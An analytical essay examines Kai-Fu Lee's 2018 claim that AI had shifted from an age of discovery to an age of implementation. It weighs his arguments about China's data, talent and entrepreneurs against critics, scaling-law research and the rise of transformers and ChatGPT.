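# Kai-Fu Lee's claim that AI moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation

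## Lee's argument in 2018

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwan-born computer scientist who ran Google's business in China and then founded Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing venture capital firm. In September 2018 he published *AI Superpowers*, a book about artificial intelligence (AI) in China and the United States. He argued that the field had moved from an age of discovery, in which advantage comes from elite researchers who make breakthroughs, to an age of implementation, in which people apply known methods and advantage comes from engineers, data and entrepreneurs. The United States had led the first age, but Lee thought China was better placed for the second.

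### Deep learning, AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

The known method was deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data to recognise patterns and make predictions. A neural network is a long list of numbers, loosely inspired by connected brain cells, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a name. Engineers give it labelled data, meaning examples paired with the right answers, and a training program adjusts the numbers until the outputs come close to those answers. In older systems, a person had to decide beforehand which features of the input mattered. Lee explained the difference in an October 2018 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. In his example, a lender can feed a deep network everything on an applicant's phone, including the battery level, and training determines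 how much each item counts. Battery level turns out to correlate slightly with repayment.

Deep learning needs many examples and a lot of computation. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, Lee worked across the corridor from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who later made deep learning succeed. Most of the technology already existed then, Lee (2018) recalled in *We Are Here To Create*, an essay for the website Edge, but the researchers lacked data and computing power. A person can start to recognise faces after seeing a few hundred, while a deep network needs vastly more. The internet eventually supplied the examples, because every click or purchase labels something. Google's banks of parallel servers, followed by graphics processors and purpose-built chips, supplied the computation.

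AlphaGo brought the method to the Chinese public. The program, built by the Google-owned British company DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to Kai-Fu Lee in an excerpt from the book. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the nineteen-year-old Chinese player then thought the best in the world, in all three games. Less than two months later China's central government issued a national AI plan that set benchmarks for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite that had frightened the United States into a space programme. By his own summary, the plan aimed at leadership in theory as well as in technology and application, so Beijing was not pursuing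 implementation alone.

### Lee's career and his stake in the outcome

Lee had worked on both discovery and implementation. His 1988 doctoral thesis used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique, to build a speech recogniser that did not have to be tuned to a single speaker. He then worked at Apple and Silicon Graphics. In 1998 he moved to Beijing to found a research laboratory for Microsoft, and from 2005 to 2009 he ran Google's business in China, as ChinaFile reports in *Kai-Fu Lee on Artificial Intelligence in China*.

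By 2018 Lee also had a financial stake in the thesis. Sinovation was a $1.7 billion firm, according to the Asia Society's announcement of *AI Superpowers*, an evening with Lee. He told the Council that it invested almost exclusively in China and that AI was its biggest area. He also said that the companies it funded "sold a lot more" after the 2017 plan came out, because banks that had read the plan became more willing to buy AI software. His companies therefore gained when customers took Chinese AI seriously, which he was urging the world to do. Lee was open about this, and Yin (2020), in *Book review*, written for the Thinking Ahead Institute, raised it as context without questioning his integrity. That seems fair. Lee's stake is not evidence against the thesis, but it is a reason to examine closely the numbers he supplied himself.

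### One breakthrough, many applications

Lee told the Council that in the sixty-two years since the field got its name there had been "really only one breakthrough", deep learning, which was about ten years old. He argued that the machines that seemed to appear in the news every week, reading scans, driving cars or beating champions, were all uses of that one algorithm. In the Edge essay he distinguished growth in applications from growth in inventions, which people often confuse. Applications were multiplying at what looked like an exponential rate, but inventions were not, and once companies had developed all the applications, the growth would stop until somebody made another discovery.

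In *The Four Waves of A.I* (2018), an essay adapted from the book for Fortune magazine, Lee likened the current period to the one in which people learned to use electric power to light rooms, cook food and run trains. Yin reports a longer version from the book, in which thousands of engineers built devices with electricity after Edison had harnessed it. They needed to know how it worked but did not have to break new ground as he had. The comparison makes two points, that a single invention can reach almost every industry and that a new appliance is not a new discovery. Lee relied on the second when he told the Council that nobody expects an electricity 2.0 or 3.0 to take over the Earth.

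Lee thought almost anyone competent could use deep learning. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis—and Proposes a Solution*, he said that the algorithms were "pretty well known to many practitioners" and that speed, execution, capital and data now decided the outcome. He expected the knowledge to stay open for two reasons. In *From Discovery to Implementation*, an interview with WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, he pointed out that the inventors of deep learning had not patented it. In *Episode 74* of the podcast Voices in AI, he said that AI researchers habitually published their code and data so that others could reproduce their results.

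If everybody has the same algorithm, other inputs must make the difference. Yin lists the book's three inputs as data, computing power and engineering talent, with data becoming more important as the age of implementation goes on. Lee argues that a few middling engineers with much more data will usually build a better system than a world-class expert with less. He had made nearly the same claim a year earlier in a paper with Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, saying that a very good scientist with a lot of data beats a "super scientist" with a little. Axios covered that paper in *New paper* (2017).

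In *AI Superpowers*, Lee pairs the shift from discovery to implementation with a second shift, from an "age of expertise" to an "age of data". The two shifts are different, although pairing them makes them sound like one event. Discovery and implementation are kinds of work, while expertise and data are inputs, and an age of implementation could easily have money or computing power as its scarce input. Lee did count computing power among AI's requirements, but he gave it little weight in comparing China and the United States, and he told WIPO that start-ups could rent machines through the cloud instead of buying them.

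Lee was also referring specifically to usage data, the records of what people do in an app, which are fed back to improve that app's predictions. For example, a lender that has made a million loans with a default rate of 3 percent makes three million more, and each one makes its system very slightly better at identifying who will repay. Lee wrote in the book that AI needs four things at once: a mass of relevant data, a strong algorithm, a narrow domain and a concrete goal. Loans, advertisements and face recognition meet these conditions. He told the Council that strategy, creative work and anything else that crosses domains did not. His thesis about data therefore applies to narrow systems, each with its own stream of records, and he made it when he expected nothing broader for decades.

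The host of Voices in AI suggested to Lee that if all AI research stopped that day, the world would still need ten or fifteen years to apply what it already had. Lee agreed entirely. He told WIPO that the age of implementation would last ten or twenty years, perhaps more.

Lee's own account of the history complicates his argument. If, as he says, most of the technology existed in the 1980s and took off only when data and computing power arrived, then the field's one breakthrough came partly from applying a known method on a larger scale. That supports his case for the importance of data, but gives less support to a sharp division between the two ages. It also weakens his grounds for expecting a quiet period, because a further increase in data and computing power might produce another breakthrough.

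### Why Lee thought this favoured China

Lee began with China's entrepreneurs. Chinese internet companies had started out copying American ones, and since everybody could copy, only the fastest and toughest survived. Yin recounts that more than 5,000 Chinese companies adopted the group-buying idea of the American firm Groupon. The winner was Meituan, whose founder, Wang Xing, had previously copied Facebook and Twitter. In an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek, *Kai-Fu Lee Says U.S. Tech Companies Aren't Ready for Chinese AI*, Lee called copying "the best training ever" and praised Wang for hiring and managing tens of thousands of couriers, messy work that American platforms preferred to leave to others. He thought such entrepreneurs suited a period in which the job was to find a commercial use for a known method and keep at it until it worked.

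Lee gave the Council some rough figures on engineers. He said the United States outnumbered China ten to one among the world's perhaps one thousand "super experts", but China had more of the hundred thousand ordinary experts and many more of the million "mini-experts". China was equipped "to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI". He attributed the American lead at the top to universities that draw the most gifted students from everywhere, which he doubted China could imitate. He gave these order-of-magnitude figures off the cuff and cited no survey, but they show how much his argument depends on which level of talent matters.

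Lee thought government policy also helped, mostly by permission and example. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that officials let companies try unproven technology and watched what happened, and that this was how Alibaba and Tencent came to run the country's payments. Local governments built things that private firms could not, such as a highway in Zhejiang province with sensors that communicate with cars. The 2017 plan mattered as a signal, and he knew of no central government funding attached to it. Private money was also plentiful. According to Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?*, Lee said at Stanford that China had received 48 percent of the world's AI venture capital in the previous year, against 38 percent for the United States.

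Data came last and counted most. Chinese users paid for meals, bicycles, shopping and taxes by phone, so their apps recorded much that an American would have done with cash or a card. Lee's estimate at the Council was a multiplication:

three to four times the users × three to four times the depth per user ≈ ten times the data

That product ranges from nine to sixteen, so his "10X" is near the bottom. The first factor is plausible. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, reported more than 800 million internet users in China, so Lee's ratio implies 200 to 270 million in the United States. The second factor is much less certain. Lee did not tell the Council whether depth meant hours, transactions or kinds of activity, and he told Voices in AI that it was two to three times, which lowers the product to between six and twelve. Ten is within both ranges,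 but it is a practitioner's guess.

Lee concluded that a Chinese company with the same skills and funding as an American one would "therefore build better AI", but he did not say how much better. In his lending example, each extra loan improves the results only "a tiny little bit", so ten times the data would not necessarily make the AI anywhere near ten times better.

IEEE Spectrum asked Lee whether Tencent, the owner of the messaging and payments app WeChat, really had more data than Google. Lee conceded that Google probably had more users, because it is international. But he thought Tencent benefited from having more uniform data, since records from Estonia may not help Google in India, and it may be better to have rich data on people who share a language, habits and ways of paying. He also thought Tencent had deeper data on each user, because the average Chinese internet user spent half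 their time online in WeChat, which combined the functions of Facebook, Uber, PayPal and a dozen other American services.

This is a good answer, and it changes the claim. The tenfold figure compares the two countries' home markets. Between the two companies, the first factor may well favor the other side, leaving the advantage of knowing one population thoroughly. The economist Preston McAfee, in *Review of AI Superpowers*, objected that such knowledge might be nearly useless outside China.

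Lee believed the results were already visible. He told the Council that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, machine translation, computer vision and drones were all Chinese, although "the technology side is still substantially behind". Valuations reflect what investors expect, so they are weaker evidence of better products than he suggested.

### The hedges, and three separate claims

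Lee publicly stated the conditions on his argument, which summaries of the book tend to omit. Asked at the Council about the age of implementation, he began with the premise that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming and immediately added that this "may very well be wrong". He was fairly confident that machines would not reach human intelligence within twenty years, but less sure that no new technology would make some kind of learning dramatically better. If one did, he said, the United States was "likely to be in a leadership position". In the Fortune essay, he wrote that the centre of gravity had moved from elite laboratories to applications "for now, at least".

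With the conditions back in place, the thesis comes apart into three claims, which rest on different evidence.

Lee's no-breakthrough premise was that no scientific advance as large as deep learning should be expected soon. He supported it with the historical count, which was one breakthrough in sixty-two years. That works out at roughly a 15 percent chance per decade, but a true rate several times higher or lower would fit the same record. In the Edge essay he also argued that nobody can predict breakthroughs, which is a good reply to people who forecast one every year but gives no reason to expect none. When WIPO asked where the next might come from, he named language understanding, quantum computing or other hardware, and the combination of brain science with AI, and gave each a 5 to 20 percent chance of making a big difference. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one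 succeeds is between 14 and 49 percent. He set no date on these odds, but they suggest he had not ruled out a breakthrough. The transformer, the network design on which large language models are built, had already been published in 2017.

The conditional claim is that if no such advance comes, those who apply known methods best will win. At Stanford, Lee said that "without big breakthroughs" the United States would struggle to keep its lead, because people understood the technology reasonably well. A breakthrough would not refute this claim, since its condition would not be met. But the claim could fail without a breakthrough if elite laboratories kept making smaller improvements and stopped publishing them. Lee told Voices in AI that companies like Google or Tencent might keep some things to themselves, though he expected sharing to prevail.

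Lee also argued that China is better placed than the United States to apply known methods. This claim depends on users, engineers, founders and officials, and it could be true even if American researchers were inventing something that made those methods obsolete. It could also be false even if Lee was right about everything else, if American companies turned out to be better at implementation. Lee himself distinguished implementation from research in a speech in California in September 2018. According to IEEE ComSoc's report, *SVIEF Kai-Fu Lee Keynote*, he expected China to pull ahead in implementation within four or five years and the United States to stay ahead in research for ten or fifteen. The distinction also reconciles remarks that otherwise conflict, such as his telling Bloomberg Businessweek that China had "more or less caught up in AI" and Voices in AI that the United States was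 "by far ahead" in research.

Lee's argument that China would lead depends on all three claims. China could also come to lead in another way, such as by making the discoveries itself, which was the aim of the 2017 plan, but that would not support the premise that discoveries had stopped mattering. Lee expected the United States to lead if a breakthrough came, but he did not tell the Council for how long. If the new method spread as freely as deep learning had, a second age of implementation would begin, and the comparison between the two countries would matter again.

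## Early reception and the disputes over data, talent and diffusion

Many early reviewers repeated Lee's distinction between the two ages but left out his conditions. Chandler wrote in Fortune that in the new age engineers "need only be competent, not geniuses". Shymanska (2019) repeated Lee's comparison of AI to electricity in *Book Review of "AI Superpowers"*. A columnist wrote in the Washington Post's *Trump is Rising to the China Challenge in the Worst Way Possible* that the breakthroughs had come from Canada, the United States and Britain, but that China was now "speeding ahead with the task of implementation". The columnist wanted Washington to build smart infrastructure and attract more immigrants. Neither Chandler nor the columnist mentioned Lee's view that another breakthrough would probably favour the United States.

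National-security writers had a similar fear. In his *National Interest* article "Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?", the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison warned that within a decade China might overtake the United States in applying AI.

Yin, otherwise an admirer, thought Lee gave Silicon Valley too little credit for producing successive generations of successful entrepreneurs. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding criticized Lee more thoroughly in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review in Foreign Affairs. They praised his account of Chinese companies but thought he did little to defend the idea of a single breakthrough. In their view, deep learning had advanced through a series of small and medium-sized innovations, which were still coming. If so, laboratories doing fundamental research could stay ahead of companies that only apply known methods, and the conditional claim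 would fail even without another breakthrough.

Some critics also thought Lee overestimated Beijing's big projects. Other analysts had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as a sign of strength, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014. Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

### What ten times the data buys

Lee's claim that more data usually beats more expertise is partly a matter of measurement, and researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu had already made some of the measurements. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took leading neural networks for four tasks and trained them on larger and larger slices of a data set, roughly doubling the slice each time and adjusting the size of the network to suit. They then measured the error on examples they had kept out of training.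 In every task the error fell along a power law:

error ≈ α × m^(−β)

Here m is the number of training examples, α depends on the task and the network's design, and β determines how fast the error falls as m grows. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the error by 10^(−β). The exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, so ten times the data cuts the error by 15 to 55 percent. Earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, in which case ten times the data would cut the error by 68 or 90 percent.

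| Task | Exponent β | Error removed by ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 14% | about 39,000 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the measured exponents. The figure for words reflects how much probability the network assigned to the right word rather than how often it was wrong, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Later studies found similar power laws in other image and language systems, according to *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023).

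Whether this supports Lee depends on the task. In these experiments better designs lowered α but left β unchanged, so a cleverer team starts with a lower error but gains from extra data at the same rate as everybody else. To match a rival with ten times its data, that team must cut α by about half in speech or image recognition. Even a world-class expert would find that hard, so Lee's rule looks sound there. In predicting words, a 14 percent cut is enough. A routine change, replacing one standard training procedure with another, lowered the error of a character-predicting network by only about 5 percent, which is worth about 1.7 times the data. But Hestness and colleagues could only compare designs that existed in 2017, and a new one might gain much more.

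Training on more data also takes more computation. When the data for word prediction grew tenfold, the best network became about five times larger. Training computation rises roughly with the size of the network times the amount of data, so it would rise about fiftyfold. A network that is too small stops benefiting from more data. One speech recogniser with 1.7 million adjustable numbers stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio. Lee's data-rich company therefore also needs many machines.

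### Why data may not help elsewhere

The power law describes what happens when engineers add more data of the same kind. A network learns the correlations in its training examples, and these may be absent or different in another setting. A phone's battery level may help predict whether a Chinese borrower will repay a loan, but it does not help in reading an X-ray. Zwetsloot and colleagues accepted that foreign companies would struggle to match Chinese ones at predicting which news stories Chinese readers want, but saw no reason to expect that skill to affect the military balance. Jason Matheny, who directed the Georgetown University research centre CSET, likewise said that data is not "a general-purpose resource". *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of a CSET report, gives the example of a self-driving tank, for which commercial data may be useless.

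Matt Sheehan divided data into five dimensions in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019). China did better on depth, as Lee had said, and on access to data from cameras in public spaces. The United States did better on quality, since its hospitals, companies and public offices had digitised more of their records, and on diversity. A system trained on a billion Chinese faces might do badly in Ethiopia or Norway. On quantity, Sheehan thought China's population was a misleading guide because WeChat had 1.1 billion users, few of them abroad, while Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide. He called his judgements relatively subjective and had no common unit for adding them up.

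Depth of data is also less useful if a company cannot combine its records. Zwetsloot and colleagues reported that Tencent had trouble joining data from its own departments, for both bureaucratic and technical reasons.

Sheehan pointed out that research could make user data less valuable. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned from games it played against itself. If such methods spread, chips and research talent would become more valuable and user data less so. Lee's argument about data therefore also depended on his premise that there would be no new breakthrough.

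### Scoring the two countries

Six months before Lee's book appeared, Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, compared the positions of the United States and China in AI in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* (2018). He estimated each country's share of the world total in hardware, data, research and commercial AI, and averaged the four. The United States scored 33 and China 17. China led only in data, for which Ding used mobile-phone users as a stand-in. China had 20 percent of the world's users and the United States had 5.5 percent.

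Ding then calculated how important data would have to be for China to match the United States. He put it at more than four times as important as each of the other inputs, though his figures give a little over five. But his count of phone users leaves out depth, or how much data each user produces. If each Chinese user produced three times as much data as a user anywhere else, which is the low end of Lee's estimate of the gap with Americans, data would need only about twice the weight of each other input. Someone who accepts Lee's guess about depth could therefore use Ding's index to argue for near parity.

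*Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot, 2019), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, compared China, the European Union and the United States on thirty measures worth 100 points in all. It divided the points for each measure among the three, usually in proportion to the raw figures. The United States got 44.2, China 32.3 and the EU 23.5. Adjusting for the number of workers raised the American score to 58.2 and lowered China's to 17.5.

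The total depends heavily on the weights, as it did in Ding's index. Castro and colleagues gave 35 points to data and adoption, the two categories closest to Lee's idea of implementation, and China outscored the United States 19.3 to 9.1 in them. The American lead came from talent, research, hardware and the development of companies. Anyone who already agreed with Lee about what mattered could read the same tables as support for him. In ITIF's 2021 update, *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, the United States still had a substantial lead, although China had narrowed it in some areas.

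The figures on talent gave less support to Lee's claim that China had more ordinary experts than the United States. Castro and colleagues counted everyone who had published an article or held a patent in AI between 2007 and 2017, and found 28,536 in the United States and 18,232 in China. Ding used a count of about 78,700 American and 39,200 Chinese experts, and reported that half of the Americans had more than ten years' experience, against a quarter of the Chinese. Although the definitions differ and neither count covers the million "mini-experts" on whom Lee also relied, both contradict his claim about ordinary experts.

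### What Chinese companies achieved

Market data as well as forecasts supported Lee's case. According to Castro and colleagues, 525 million people in China used mobile payments in 2018, or 45 percent of the population counted, compared with 55 million, or 20 percent, in the United States. They also reported that 32 percent of Chinese firms were adopting AI, against 22 percent of American ones. Yin noted that by July 2020 Meituan was worth $130 billion, while Groupon, which it had copied, was worth just over $500 million.

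Hestness and colleagues tested two leading speech recognition systems, including Baidu's Deep Speech 2, using 11,940 hours of labelled recordings. Face recognition suited China even better. MacroPolo described partnerships in which start-ups and the police collected hundreds of millions of face scans, which the authorities used to build a national surveillance system and track the Uighur minority. Sheehan added that many cameras had no AI and that others fed systems that could not store or combine the footage properly. The companies owed part of this advantage to the state's willingness to share its camera footage, so the advantage is weaker evidence for Lee's claims about entrepreneurs.

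TikTok is a better example of what Lee had in mind. The short-video app, owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, uses records of what people watch to choose what to show them next. That is a narrow task with a clear goal and constant feedback, the conditions Lee had set for deep learning. By July 2019 Sheehan was already describing its success outside China as major. That success partly answers McAfee's objection that knowledge of Chinese consumers might be useless abroad. ByteDance could collect new records from foreign users, so it could use its skill in building and improving a product abroad even where its Chinese data didn't apply. This supports Lee's view of Chinese entrepreneurs more than his emphasis on the size of the home market.

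### Ding's argument about diffusion

In July 2019 Ding was still arguing that people exaggerated China's strength in AI (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). Over the next few years he developed a different reason for this view. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argued that assessments of national power give too much weight to invention and too little to diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy. The same criticism applies to his own 2018 index, which counted experts, conference papers and start-ups but not the businesses using AI.

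Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, applies the argument to general-purpose technologies, which can improve work in almost every industry. In the Sinica interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, he said that leadership depends less on creating "the most brilliant Silicon Valleys" than on having strong channels for diffusion. Lee's similar claim is conditional, but Ding holds that diffusion matters more than invention even when breakthroughs keep coming.

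Electricity is a standard example of slow diffusion. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not get most of their driving power from electric motors until around 1920. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts gained little. The large gains came from putting a small motor on each machine and rearranging the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and engineers who could plan them. The long delay shows that, besides having the tinkerers in Lee's account, a country has to train them and get their knowledge into ordinary firms.

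Ding draws on the industrial revolutions in Britain, Germany and the United States. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he also compared China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which was much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. His evidence was that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and important industrial software. He told The Wire China that the United States was better at spreading key technologies. Ding thus accepts that implementation is important but rejects Lee's view that China has the advantage in it.

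China's diffusion deficit does not by itself show that the United States spreads technology better. The deficit is the gap between China's capacity to invent technology and its capacity to spread it, so it would grow if China became better at inventing while its businesses adopted technology at the same rate as before. Showing a US advantage requires comparing the two countries directly, and the adoption figures from Castro and colleagues favour China.

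The best reply to Ding is that a country that was slow to adopt an old technology can sometimes adopt the next one faster. Chinese shoppers who had never relied on credit cards had less reason to resist paying by phone. Perhaps firms without much old software will also find it easier to adopt AI. Governments can speed this up, and Sheehan reported that Beijing was paying local authorities to digitise records and use AI tools. The political scientist Daniel Drezner called Ding's account "apolitical" in the title of his contribution to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on the book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

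The reply is stronger for consumer apps than for factories and hospitals. A shopper can start paying by phone in an afternoon, but a hospital with handwritten records has to digitise them before it can train a model on them. Lee largely agreed. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, he credited the United States with a decisive advantage in many business uses of AI because its companies kept more standardised data. He and Ding therefore disagree more about how much a lead in consumer apps is worth to a whole economy than about which country was ahead in which industries.

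## Transformers, scaling and ChatGPT, 2017 to January 2025

In June 2017, fifteen months before *AI Superpowers* came out, a team working mostly at Google published the design of the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), presenting it mainly as a faster and more accurate way to translate between languages. Around the start of 2020, Lee was still saying, in the Project Syndicate interview *The Art of AI*, that AI had moved from the age of discovery to the age of implementation. He thought machines with general intelligence were many decades away, because they would need a string of breakthroughs at least as large as deep learning. The abilities he listed as missing included understanding language, learning across domains and learning from a few examples.

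A few months later, in May 2020, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI released *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), a paper on its large language model GPT-3. "Few-shot" means from a few examples.

### How a transformer learns from text

Before 2017 most language systems were recurrent networks, the best-known type being the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Recurrent networks process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Each step depends on the previous result, so a computer cannot process all the words at once. The network also has to retain information from an early word over many steps for it to affect a late one.

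A transformer compares the words directly, through a calculation called attention. The network first turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. From that list it computes three more, a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the information that would help to interpret the token, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value is that information. To update one token, the network scores its query against the key of every token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For all the tokens together, the formula is:

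attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. In the sentence "The bank refused the loan because it was too risky", a well-trained network might give "loan" a large weight when updating "it".

During training, a graphics processor can work on a whole passage at once, because a transformer doesn't have to process the tokens in order. The larger of the two main models in Vaswani and colleagues' paper took three and a half days to train on eight processors. It beat the best earlier system at translating English into German, using less than a third of the computation.

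The team trained the transformer on 4.5 million pairs of sentences, though, which were labelled examples of the kind Lee's argument assumed. Developers no longer needed labels once they combined the transformer with an older idea, next-word training, in which the text itself supplies the right answers. A program feeds the network a passage and hides what follows. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then checks which token did come next and adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. The network's error, called the loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the right token. A p of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a p of one tenth gives 2.3.

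Before GPT-3, developers who trained networks this way usually trained them again on labelled examples of each task. Brown and colleagues put the number of examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands per task. They instead wrote an instruction and typically ten to a hundred worked examples into the prompt, the text that the network continues, without changing its parameters. GPT-3 answered 71.2 percent of the questions in one trivia test correctly, against 68 percent for the best system built for that purpose. On a set of real search queries it scored 29.9 percent, against 44.5 percent for a specialised system that could look up information. Labelled data still helped, but one network could now attempt dozens of tasks without a separate training set for each.

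Lee's 2018 argument had depended on every task needing its own records, which would give a company with many users a head start in each business it entered. In a February talk to The Economic Club of New York (2024), Lee named the need to retrain for every domain as the old weakness of AI. OpenAI had brought the new approach to the public in November 2022 with the chatbot ChatGPT. Lee told the club that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while TikTok had needed nine.

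### Scaling laws and the new scarce inputs

OpenAI had reason to expect that a larger network would do better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, provided the other two were not holding it back:

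loss ≈ (N₀ / N)^0.076

loss ≈ (D₀ / D)^0.095

loss ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the computing power, while N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on the text and how it is divided into tokens. Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent (10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss would take about a million times the computing power. These gains are small for the computing power required, but the trend was so steady that a laboratory could estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. The network's proportions had little effect on the loss.

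Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected the recipe. They trained more than 400 models at Google's DeepMind and fitted a formula with separate terms for the network and the text:

loss ≈ E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The second term falls as the network grows, and the third falls as the amount of training text grows. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed computing budget a larger network means less text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in budget to train a network 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount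 of computation that DeepMind had used for the much larger Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Twenty tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

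By the same rule, a network the size of GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Brown and colleagues had collected about 500 billion, most of them filtered from a public archive of web pages. Good text and computing power had both become scarce. By the 6 × N × D formula, training GPT-3 took about 14,000 times as much computation as the larger translation model of 2017. Lee had told WIPO in 2018 that start-ups could rent machines through the cloud, but few could have rented on this scale.

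Usage data helped much less in training such a model, because records of what people tap, buy and watch contain little of the knowledge in books and web pages. In a December talk at Stanford, *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), Lee said he thought the United States might have more text of the necessary quality, while China's advantage lay in records of app use, which had made ByteDance so successful.

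Labelling also continued in another form. Lee told the Economic Club that his language-model company, 01.AI, hired people to compare two answers to a complex question and explain which was better. A company can get that kind of data by hiring capable people, without having hundreds of millions of users. Lee said in the same talk that his old maxim about data still held, because more data still made AI better. That is true, but the maxim had favoured China because he was thinking of data from large numbers of users.

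### Discovery or engineering?

These years can be read as a new age of discovery, because researchers at the elite laboratories of Google, OpenAI and DeepMind found things that nobody had known. Lee came close to this view at Stanford, where he named the transformer and deep learning among the big events that had made his early hopes for AI a reality.

The other reading is that scaling was engineering. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that language systems already commonly used attention, usually added to recurrent networks. Brown and colleagues described their training method as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the one behind GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. On this reading, OpenAI did what Lee had expected successful companies to do by taking a published method and applying it with more determination than anyone else.

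*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much of the progress came from ideas and how much from scale. It fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which better methods let the same number of parameters or tokens achieve more each year. The paper estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. It attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains in performance to larger models and data sets, and 5 to 40 percent to better algorithms. Adopting the transformer improved performance as much as using about seven times the computing power, with a plausible range of 3 to 46 times. The ranges are wide partly because developers tended to introduce new ideas and larger models together.

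For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much extra computation the older versions needed to reach the same loss. Most of the individual changes saved less than half the computation, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. It seems to have made the loss fall faster as computing power grew, whereas the Baidu researchers had found in 2017 that better designs lowered the error without making it fall faster as data grew.

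If the trend held up to the computing budgets of 2023, using the transformer would be equivalent to having about 350 times the computing power. Adopting Chinchilla's balance between parameters and text multiplies that gain by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. The extrapolation is long, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. A small error in the measured slopes would change the result a great deal.

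The two estimates for the transformer, 7 and 350, differ so much partly because Ho and colleagues used a formula that gave it nearly the same advantage at every scale, while Gundlach and colleagues let the advantage grow with scale. If it does grow, dividing the credit between ideas and computing power is somewhat artificial, since each made the other more valuable. An LSTM could have used the extra processors too, but much less efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large-scale training, and includes a model of the extreme case, in which a better algorithm achieves nothing until there is enough computing power to use it.

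The transformer and the scaling results together should count as a breakthrough, at least by the standard Lee applied to deep learning, so the premise of no new breakthrough was wrong. Lee described deep learning as mostly old technology given more data and computing power, so dismissing GPT-3 as an old method on a larger scale would mean dismissing deep learning too.

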